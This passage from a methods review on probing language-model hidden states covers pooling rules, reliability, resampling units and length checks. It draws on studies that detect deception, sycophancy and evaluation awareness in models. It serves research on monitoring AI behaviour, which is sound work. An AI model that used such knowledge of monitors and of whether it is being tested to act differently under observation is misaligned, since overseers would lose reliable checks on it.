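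The best rule for detecting a topic may not be the best for measuring how much of a text is about it. Hazenoot and colleagues built ten-sentence paragraphs with between zero and ten sentences on the topic and checked how closely each probe's score followed that number. For environmental paragraphs, the rank correlation was 0.90 to 0.93 for the mean and 0.70 to 0.80 for the last token, the rule they had selected for this topic by validation accuracy. Across all topics and models, the mean did better than the selected rule in ten of twelve cases. In one of the other two, the selected rule was the mean itself, and in the other, max pooling did slightly better. This test favors the mean because each extra sentence on the topic changes a fixed share of the tokens.

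### Do trained weights help?

With enough training data, attention pooling should match the mean, because setting its query to zero weights all tokens equally. In Bajwa and Poesio's study, it did so on data similar to the training data. Attention pooling had an AUROC of 0.996 for high-stakes texts and 0.974 for sycophancy, compared with 0.993 and 0.970 for logistic regression on the mean. Both methods reached 1.000 for deception.

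On new data, attention did better than that probe on two of the four test sets and worse on the other two. It scored 0.019 lower on high-stakes conversations and 0.049 lower on the deceptive replies with different wording. It scored higher on sycophancy (0.861 compared with 0.825), where the new arithmetic questions used the same template as the training data, with the answer again at the end. Trained attention weights may therefore help when the evidence stays where it was in training and do harm when it moves. But the two probes also differed in their optimiser and in how strongly training penalised large weights, so pooling may not account for the whole difference.

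Hand-written examples from McKenzie and colleagues show that attention doesn't remove the weaknesses of simpler rules. Their attention probe classified a question about leaving through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not when they removed the word "emergency". This is the kind of error one would expect from taking the maximum. Putting a harmful request after a harmless one about a holiday in Barcelona lowered the score, much as harmless tokens lower a mean.

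### Three explanations for the disagreement

One explanation is that properties differ in how concentrated their evidence is. Suppose that token scores have the same spread at every position, and let $g_t$ be the gap between the class means at token $t$, measured in standard deviations. The last token separates the classes by $g_n$. The mean separates them by the average gap $\bar{g}$ multiplied by the square root of the effective number of tokens, so it is the better rule when

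$$\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}\;\bar{g} > g_n$$

If only the last token of a 12-token reply differs between the classes, the average gap is $g_n/12$. With independent scores, the left side is $0.29\,g_n$, so the last token separates the classes 3.5 times as well as the mean. Now suppose the gap is equal at all 58 tokens, the median length of the high-stakes training texts of Bajwa and Poesio, and their scores are correlated enough to count as only ten independent ones. The mean then separates the classes 3.2 times as well as the last token. In practice, the last token does better than this second example suggests, because its hidden state can contain information from earlier tokens.

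This explains the contrast between high stakes and sycophancy well. The sycophancy replies differ mainly in the final answer, so we know where the evidence is without inferring it from the results. Elsewhere the explanation is weaker, because researchers proposed it after seeing which rule did best. It also doesn't fit the results for the maximum. Sadeghi and Becker regard sentiment as more spread out than truthfulness, so the maximum should have had a larger loss on sentiment, but its average loss was smaller there (0.058, compared with 0.081 on truthfulness).

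A second explanation is that some directions were fitted under one rule and scored under another. This could account for much of the maximum's weaker results, but probably not all of them. McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe specifically for the maximum, and it still did worse than the mean on most datasets. However, training through a maximum is difficult because only one token per text affects each adjustment of the direction. Sadeghi and Becker also used the maximum to score directions fitted to averaged states, and this was never better than using the last token. Those directions reflect every position, but averages vary less than single tokens, so the fit still did not match the scoring.

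A mismatch of this kind cannot explain why the last token did well in some studies and poorly in others, because researchers fitted the last-token probes at the last token in all of them. The kind of token changed only in the shortened deception replies.

The third explanation is that trained weights need more examples. McKenzie and colleagues found that the mean did best when the training set was small, while attention and softmax needed a minimum amount of data to reach their best results. This is unsurprising for attention, because its query adds one parameter for each entry in the hidden state. But softmax has as many trained parameters as the mean, so its need for data must have another cause, perhaps that its weights depend on a direction that is still poor early in training.

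In Bajwa and Poesio's results, how attention compares with logistic regression on the mean doesn't closely follow the number of training examples. Deception had by far the smallest training set, about 490 texts for a query with 4,096 entries, and attention gained 0.015 on one deception test and lost 0.049 on the other. With around 3,000 texts, it lost on high stakes and gained on sycophancy. A shortage of examples may have contributed, but where the evidence appeared in the new texts seems to have mattered at least as much.

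The studies also differ in how closely the test texts resemble the fitting texts, which none of the three explanations covers. Hazenoot and colleagues, like Sadeghi and Becker, tested on held-out texts from the same sources as the fitting texts, and the last token did well in both studies. For high-stakes texts, Bajwa and Poesio found that the last token's disadvantage with logistic regression grew from 0.025 on familiar data to 0.088 on real conversations. But with the mean difference, it shrank from 0.077 to 0.050, so we can't conclude that the last token always transfers badly.

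### Comparisons that could tell them apart

Researchers could measure the effect of mismatched fitting by pairing every way of fitting with every way of scoring, on the same texts and at the same layer. The table shows these combinations for truthfulness in Qwen, using Sadeghi and Becker's results.

| Direction fitted to | Scored at last token | Scored by mean | Scored by maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
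| Last-token states | 0.957 | Untested | 0.865 |
| Averaged states | Untested | 0.950 | No better than 0.957 |
| States at every token | Untested | Untested | Untested |

The most useful missing result is in the bottom right corner. If fitting the direction at every token brought the maximum's AUROC close to 0.957, the mismatch would explain most of the loss, whereas an AUROC still near 0.865 would point to the maximum itself. This test is best run with a direction that adjusts for the spread within classes. When all texts have the same length, a plain mean difference gives the same direction whether it is fitted to averaged states or to every token, so the last two rows would be identical.

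Researchers could use the mixed paragraphs of Hazenoot and colleagues to test whether concentration matters. They could compare paragraphs with no sentence on the topic to paragraphs with one, three or ten, and calculate the AUROC of each rule, including the maximum token score. If concentration matters, the maximum should do best relative to the mean when there is only one such sentence, and lose that advantage as the number rises. Moving the single sentence from the end of the paragraph to the beginning would show how much the last token's score depends on where the sentence is.

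To study trained weights, researchers could train attention probes on random subsets of 100 to 8,000 texts. One version would learn both the query and value directions, while another would learn only the query and take its value direction from a mean-pooled probe. If the second version needed far fewer examples, the difficulty would lie in learning both directions together, not in learning which tokens to weight. Testing both versions on familiar and unfamiliar texts would also show whether more data of the same kind helps when the evidence appears in a different part of the text.

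## How can the reliability of a pooled score be measured?

Reliability is the share of the variance in pooled scores that comes from stable differences between texts. When one reply gets a higher pooled score than another, the difference might recur if the model answered both prompts again, or it might come from a few words the model happened to use.

### The formula

Let $B$ be the variance of the true mean scores between texts, $W$ the variance of token scores within a text, and $m$ the effective number of tokens, which is smaller than the actual number when scores are correlated. The reliability of the mean is

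$$\frac{B}{B + W/m}$$

With $B = 1$ and $W = 25$, the reliability is 0.29 at $m = 10$ and 0.80 at $m = 100$. If nine real tokens carry as much information as one independent token, a reliability of 0.80 requires 900 real tokens.

Replacing $m$ with $km$ gives the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how reliable a test becomes when they make it $k$ times as long:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

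The Spearman-Brown formula, $kr/(1+(k-1)r)$, estimates the reliability of an average of $k$ comparable measurements from the reliability $r$ of a single one. For $k = 10$, a reliability of 0.29 becomes 0.80. For $k = 2$, the formula reduces to $2r/(1+r)$, which gives the reliability of a whole-text score when $r$ is the correlation, across texts, between the scores of the two halves. Reliability can also be calculated with a variance formula. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) used both methods on human ratings of abstract words and found a reliability of 0.916 with the variance formula and 0.909 with 1,000 random splits of the raters.

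Low reliability makes real relationships harder to detect, because the correlation between two measures is normally no higher than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. A pooled score with a reliability of 0.29 would correlate at 0.54 at most with even a perfect measure of the property. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026), which studies the effects of individual attention heads, therefore checks reliability first. It calls an effect unresolvable if the correlation between two halves of the data is below 0.3, and does not treat a small correlation with such an effect as evidence that no relationship exists.

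Reliability also depends on how much the texts differ from one another. If a researcher scores only very similar texts and $B$ falls to 0.25, reliability at $m = 100$ drops from 0.80 to 0.50, even though each score is as precise as before.

A direction can give reliable scores without measuring the intended property. For example, a direction that responds to bullet points would give very stable scores in a collection where some texts are full of lists. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) reports a real case involving evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model represents that someone is testing it. Noël wrote six ways of framing a prompt as a test and six ways of framing it as ordinary use, then fitted a mean-difference direction for each of the 36 pairs, using the same task texts for every pair. Two directions from the same pair, fitted to different halves of the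 tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37. The measurement would therefore look almost perfect if it were checked only by splitting the tasks, even though much of each direction came from the wording of the framings.

Noël then measured how well the directions separated test prompts from ordinary ones in four Qwen models. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the results. The reliability of a comparison between models was 0.018. It would rise to only 0.021 with an unlimited number of tasks, but to 0.54 with an unlimited number of framings. A reliability estimate therefore covers only the factors that the researcher varied.

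### Splitting texts and regenerating them

The easiest way to estimate reliability requires no new text. The researcher splits each text into two parts, pools each part separately, correlates the two scores across texts and applies the Spearman–Brown formula.

Splitting a text into odd and even tokens overestimates reliability because neighbouring tokens share much of their noise. If there are no stable differences between texts ($B = 0$) and neighbouring tokens correlate at 0.8 in the first-order model, the true reliability is zero. In a long text of $n$ tokens, the mean of the odd tokens then has a variance of $9.11W/n$, and its covariance with the mean of the even tokens is $8.89W/n$. The two means correlate at 0.98, which gives a reliability of 0.99 under the Spearman–Brown formula. The first and second halves of a 900-token text would correlate at only 0.005.

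Contiguous blocks are therefore much better, but they can still overestimate reliability if the correlation between token scores fades slowly with distance. If scores $k$ tokens apart have a correlation of $1/\sqrt{1+k}$, the two halves of a 900-token text correlate at 0.44 even when there are no stable differences between texts. Leaving a gap between the blocks helps only a little. Blocks should be long compared with the distance over which scores stay correlated, and alternating them between the halves keeps the openings of the texts from all falling in the same half.

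Luongo, Marocco and Milano (2026), in *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection*, used this kind of split on people's descriptions of their own depression and worry. They projected sentence embeddings onto axes such as happy to sad, and scored the odd and even sentences or words of each response separately. This is safer than using alternate tokens from a language model, because each half has its own embedding and contains no context from the other. Reliability was 0.79 to 0.89 for words that people picked from a list, but 0.21 to 0.61 for paragraphs with a single embedding. Averaging sentence scores instead raised the paragraph range to 0.49 to 0.86. On the least reliable axis, reliability rose from 0.21 to 0.49, and the correlation with a depression questionnaire rose from 0.13 to 0.50.

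The Spearman–Brown formula works for the mean but not for every pooling rule. The maximum of a text is not the average of the maxima of its halves, and a last-token score comes from a single token, so it can't be split. For these rules, researchers can generate several responses to each prompt, divide the responses into two groups and correlate the groups' average scores across prompts. This method also suits any score meant to describe how a model responds to a prompt, because a single response may be unrepresentative by chance.

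*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured the reliability of changes in accuracy this way. Eight models answered each question 20 times with irrelevant context and 20 times without it. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, the changes for each question correlated at 0.73 on average between random halves of the runs, and the full set of runs had a reliability of at least 0.75 for every model. The same procedure works for pooled scores, except when the document is fixed, because the model then computes essentially the same hidden states every time. Paraphrases of a fixed document can still show how much its wording affects the score.

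### Bootstrapping over texts or prompts

A bootstrap draws a new sample from the data with replacement, recalculates the result, and repeats this many times to see how much the result varies. Researchers should draw whole texts with all their tokens, or whole prompts with all their responses if several texts come from the same prompt.

Drawing individual tokens makes intervals too narrow. Take 100 texts of 400 tokens each, with $B = 1$, $W = 25$ and an effective number of 40 tokens per text. The standard error of the group's average score is

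$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 25/40}{100}} = 0.127$$

Treating the 40,000 tokens as independent gives a standard error of $\sqrt{26/40{,}000} = 0.025$, so the interval is only a fifth as wide as it should be. Doubling the length of every text would shrink this incorrect estimate to 0.018, but the true standard error can't fall below 0.1 without more texts.

Responses to the same prompt cause a similar problem. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) analysed 8,830 responses from Gemini models to 350 prompts, and found a correlation of 0.171 between responses that shared a prompt. With about 25 responses per prompt, this inflates the variance by a factor of $1 + 24.2 \times 0.171 \approx 5.1$, so the responses are equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones. The paper acknowledges that its intervals should be about 2.3 times as wide. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this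 problem by treating a prompt, its paraphrases and all their responses as one unit. For one of its measurements, counting every row separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

The choice of which unit to treat as independent can change a conclusion. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) tested whether training a model to write in a shorter, plainer style also changed how often it answered ambiguous questions about social groups. The 8,139 questions were built from 264 templates. When Han treated the questions as independent, all three retrained versions differed significantly from the original model. When Han resampled templates instead, the intervals for two of the three differences included zero.

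A bootstrap can't make up for having too few prompts. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) resamples templates and then items within them, but it has only three or four groups of templates, so it also reports simpler intervals. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), resampling 20 items, each with its 84 responses, raised one p-value from 0.025 to 0.18. The paper keeps the smaller value because the effect had the same sign in 99.5% of the resamples and a few unstable resamples produced most of the increase. Neither p-value is very trustworthy, since both rely on only 20 items.

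The interval also leaves out the uncertainty from fitting the direction, unless the direction is refitted in every resample. A quicker check is to fit the direction separately on two halves of the training data and take the cosine between the results. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) splits patients this way to measure how similar two estimates of the same direction would be at its sample size.

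### Weighting by text or by token

Researchers often average scores over a group of texts, such as all replies with a given persona. Pooling all the tokens in the group gives a text of 1,000 tokens ten times the weight of one with 100. Suppose nine replies have 100 tokens each and a mean score of 0, and a tenth has 2,100 tokens and a mean of 1. The average over replies is 0.1, but the average over tokens is 0.7. Weighting by token also leaves the group with an effective number of texts of only

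$$\frac{(\sum_i n_i)^2}{\sum_i n_i^2} = \frac{3000^2}{9 \times 100^2 + 2100^2} = 2$$

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) avoids this when measuring the probability a model assigned to its own words. It averages the token probabilities within each response first, then across responses.

Because short texts have noisier means, the most precise average weights each text by $1/(B + W/m)$, which is proportional to its reliability. With $B = 1$ and $W = 25$, a text with $m = 100$ gets 2.8 times the weight of one with $m = 10$, whereas weighting by token count would give it 10 times the weight. But if longer replies also tend to score higher, any weighting that favours them changes what the average describes, so equal weights are the safer default for a question about the typical reply.

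### Checks for length

The first check is the correlation between pooled scores and text length. *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) measured this for a confidence score based on the first token of a model's answer. Across three models and two question sets, the score's correlation with answer length ranged from −0.11 to −0.25. Wrong answers tended to be both longer and less confident, so correctness could explain part of this correlation. After controlling for correctness, the correlation ranged from −0.02 to −0.18. It was near zero on one question set but remained at −0.17 and −0.18 for two models on the other.

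A partial correlation removes the linear effect of a third variable. For a score $s$, a property $y$ and a length $n$, the correlation between score and property with length held constant is

$$r_{sy \cdot n} = \frac{r_{sy} - r_{sn}\,r_{yn}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{sn}^2)(1 - r_{yn}^2)}}$$

If score and property correlate at 0.6, score and length at 0.7, and property and length at 0.8, the partial correlation is only 0.09.

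In *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, Li, Wu and Cui (2026) tested whether sentence embeddings contain information about how many separate statements a sentence makes. The number of tokens alone correlated with human counts at 0.81, higher than two of their three linear probes. With length held constant, the token count's correlation fell to −0.04, while the probes still correlated at 0.40 to 0.49.

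Li and colleagues also compared pairs of sentences with exactly the same number of tokens but different human counts, which avoids assuming that length has a linear effect. The probes ordered 67% to 71% of 2,341 such pairs correctly, where chance is 50%. The pairs came from only 539 sentences, so each sentence appeared in almost nine pairs on average. They treated the pairs as independent when resampling, which probably makes their intervals for this test too narrow.

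Another check is to add neutral text until both classes have the same length. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, used it in a small study of deception in a Qwen model. The score was residual rank, which measures how far a prompt's hidden states spread beyond their eight strongest dimensions. Prompts that told the model to lie were longer than honest ones, so Nyoma put repeated "Note:" tokens in front of the honest prompts. The lies still scored higher in all 20 pairs, but the padding raised the average honest score from 0.160 to 0.179, closing about a quarter of the gap to the lies' average of 0.238.

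Padding in front of a text also changes the text's own hidden states, and repeated filler is unlike the model's usual input. If only one class gets padding, the filler becomes a new difference between the classes. Padding both classes, in different amounts, reduces that problem.

Truncating texts to a common length is easy in a causal model, because researchers can cut the list of token scores without running the model again. But the opening of a text can differ in content from the rest. Han cut long training replies at a sentence boundary to match the length of shorter ones. The share of replies with hedging fell from 51.5% to 23.5%, and the share with a clarifying question fell from 33.7% to 8.7%, because both tended to come late in a reply. The shortened replies would probably score lower on a direction for uncertainty, which would correctly reflect the missing content.

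### Should researchers adjust for length?

These checks are harder to interpret when the condition under study makes responses longer, because length is then a mediator, a variable on the path from cause to effect. Suppose a persona prompt raises a score by 0.5, of which 0.2 comes from the extra things the model says in a longer reply. Adjusting for length would leave 0.3. This is the persona's effect apart from length, but it understates the total effect of using the persona.

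In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared answers to the same tasks with and without an expert role, using a language model to rate each answer from 1 to 5. They call answer length a mediator, meaning that the role can change ratings by changing length, and report results with and without controlling for length. The table shows the role's effect in Qwen models, where it lengthened answers most.

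| Rating | All pairs | Pairs of similar length | Regression adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert depth | +0.965 | +0.459 | +0.357 |
| Avoiding unsupported specifics | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.009 |

Ji and colleagues conclude that longer answers do not fully explain the gain in depth. They attribute the small loss on the second rating to the extra length, which leaves more room for invented details, but still count this loss as a drawback of using the role.

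Han goes further and rejects the adjustment. The style training had also made the model omit required risk warnings from investment advice about 22 percentage points more often, and had shortened typical replies from at least 1,329 characters to 152. When Han added length to a regression, the training's effect changed sign. Han discarded that result because length was itself an outcome of the training, and instead told both the original and the retrained model how long their replies should be. The gap in omitted warnings was 3 to 5 points at targets of 400 and 800 characters, and indistinguishable from zero at 100 and 200. Han compared replies by requested length because actual length is also an outcome.

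This shows that a difference in length is enough to produce most of the gap, but Han notes that it doesn't prove the original gap arose that way. Han also warns that no one can confirm from the surviving records which version of the model produced each set of investment replies.

Assigning length is the better method when possible. Regression adjustment needs the strong assumption that nothing else affects both length and score, and matching has a similar weakness. If a role usually lengthens answers, the pairs of similar length may come from unusual tasks, perhaps ones with a fixed format, where the role has less effect overall. This could partly explain the fall from 0.965 to 0.459.

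Researchers also have to separate a real effect of length on pooled scores from one that the pooling rule creates. The maximum, for instance, tends to rise with length even if the distribution of token scores is unchanged, and researchers should not count this rise as part of the condition's effect. For the mean, a report should give the unadjusted difference between conditions as the total effect, and then the difference at an assigned or common length. For the maximum, every comparison should use equal numbers of tokens.

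### Control directions and a text-only baseline

A random-direction control replaces $v$ with random vectors and keeps the mask, pooling rule and test texts the same. If many random directions also separate the classes well, the classes must differ in ways that affect the hidden states broadly, such as format or subject. The random vectors should vary along the same dimensions as real hidden states. Otherwise, most of them will have only a small component along the dimensions with the most variance, and $v$ will outperform them too easily.

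A shuffled-label control assigns the training labels at random, refits the direction and evaluates it on the test texts with their true labels. Because it repeats every step of the fitting, it also shows how much a researcher gains by choosing among many options. For example, with 50 texts in each class, the AUROC of meaningless scores has a standard deviation of about 0.06. Taking the best of 30 independent layers, and reversing the sign whenever that helps, would typically give an AUROC of about 0.63. The gain would be smaller with real layers because they resemble each other, but the control must still go through the same selection. Texts that come from the same prompt should share a label in the shuffle.

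One control run is not enough, because the results vary from draw to draw. Noël ran both kinds of control and found that their results differed more in spread than in average, so each comparison needs the spread from its own control. The study's test set contrasted synthetic multiple-choice questions with real user requests, which look very different on the page. Directions with no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores.

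A text-only baseline tests for such surface differences by predicting the label from length, word counts, punctuation and formatting, without using hidden states. If it predicts the label as well as the pooled score does, the score's accuracy is not evidence that the direction captures anything beyond these surface features.

Researchers should tune a baseline as carefully as the method they compare it with. Luongo and colleagues compared their projections with VADER, a sentiment score based on a word list. On short responses the two did about equally well, and on paragraphs the projections' correlations with the questionnaires were 0.22 to 0.28 higher. But for paragraphs, they picked the best of three ways of pooling the projections, while they applied VADER only to the whole text. Judging by their published correlations, a projection that also used the whole text would have beaten VADER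 by about 0.02 to 0.19.

### What a paper needs to report

Small unreported choices can change a result more than the effect under study. Noël tried 12 ways of reconstructing a published measurement, all consistent with its description. They differed in which layers they considered, whether they counted the start token and blank tokens, whether they cut long prompts, and how the file marked line endings. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the results, more than any other single source. To reproduce a pooled score, other researchers need at least the following:

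| Step | Details |
|---|---|
| Model and texts | Exact model version, chat template, line endings, any length limit, and whether the model wrote the texts or only read them |
| Hidden states | The layer, the point within it, and the data used to choose it |
| Direction | Fitting texts and labels, all prompt wordings, fitting method and penalty, mask and pooling in fitting, scaling, centring and sign |
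| Scoring mask | Which speakers count, and what happens to the first token, template tokens and blank tokens |
| Pooling rule | The formula with every setting, whether projection comes first, and how it handles texts shorter than a window |
| Threshold | Its value, the data behind it and the error rates it aimed for |
| Statistics | Numbers of prompts, texts and tokens, weighting by text or token, the unit of resampling, and the reliability estimate with the type of split |
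| Checks | Lengths in each class, correlation with length, and results for control directions and the text-only baseline |

Publishing the direction and the individual token scores is even better, because anyone can then apply a different mask or pooling rule without running the model. Noël could reanalyse two earlier studies only because their directions, prompts and scores for each layer were public.
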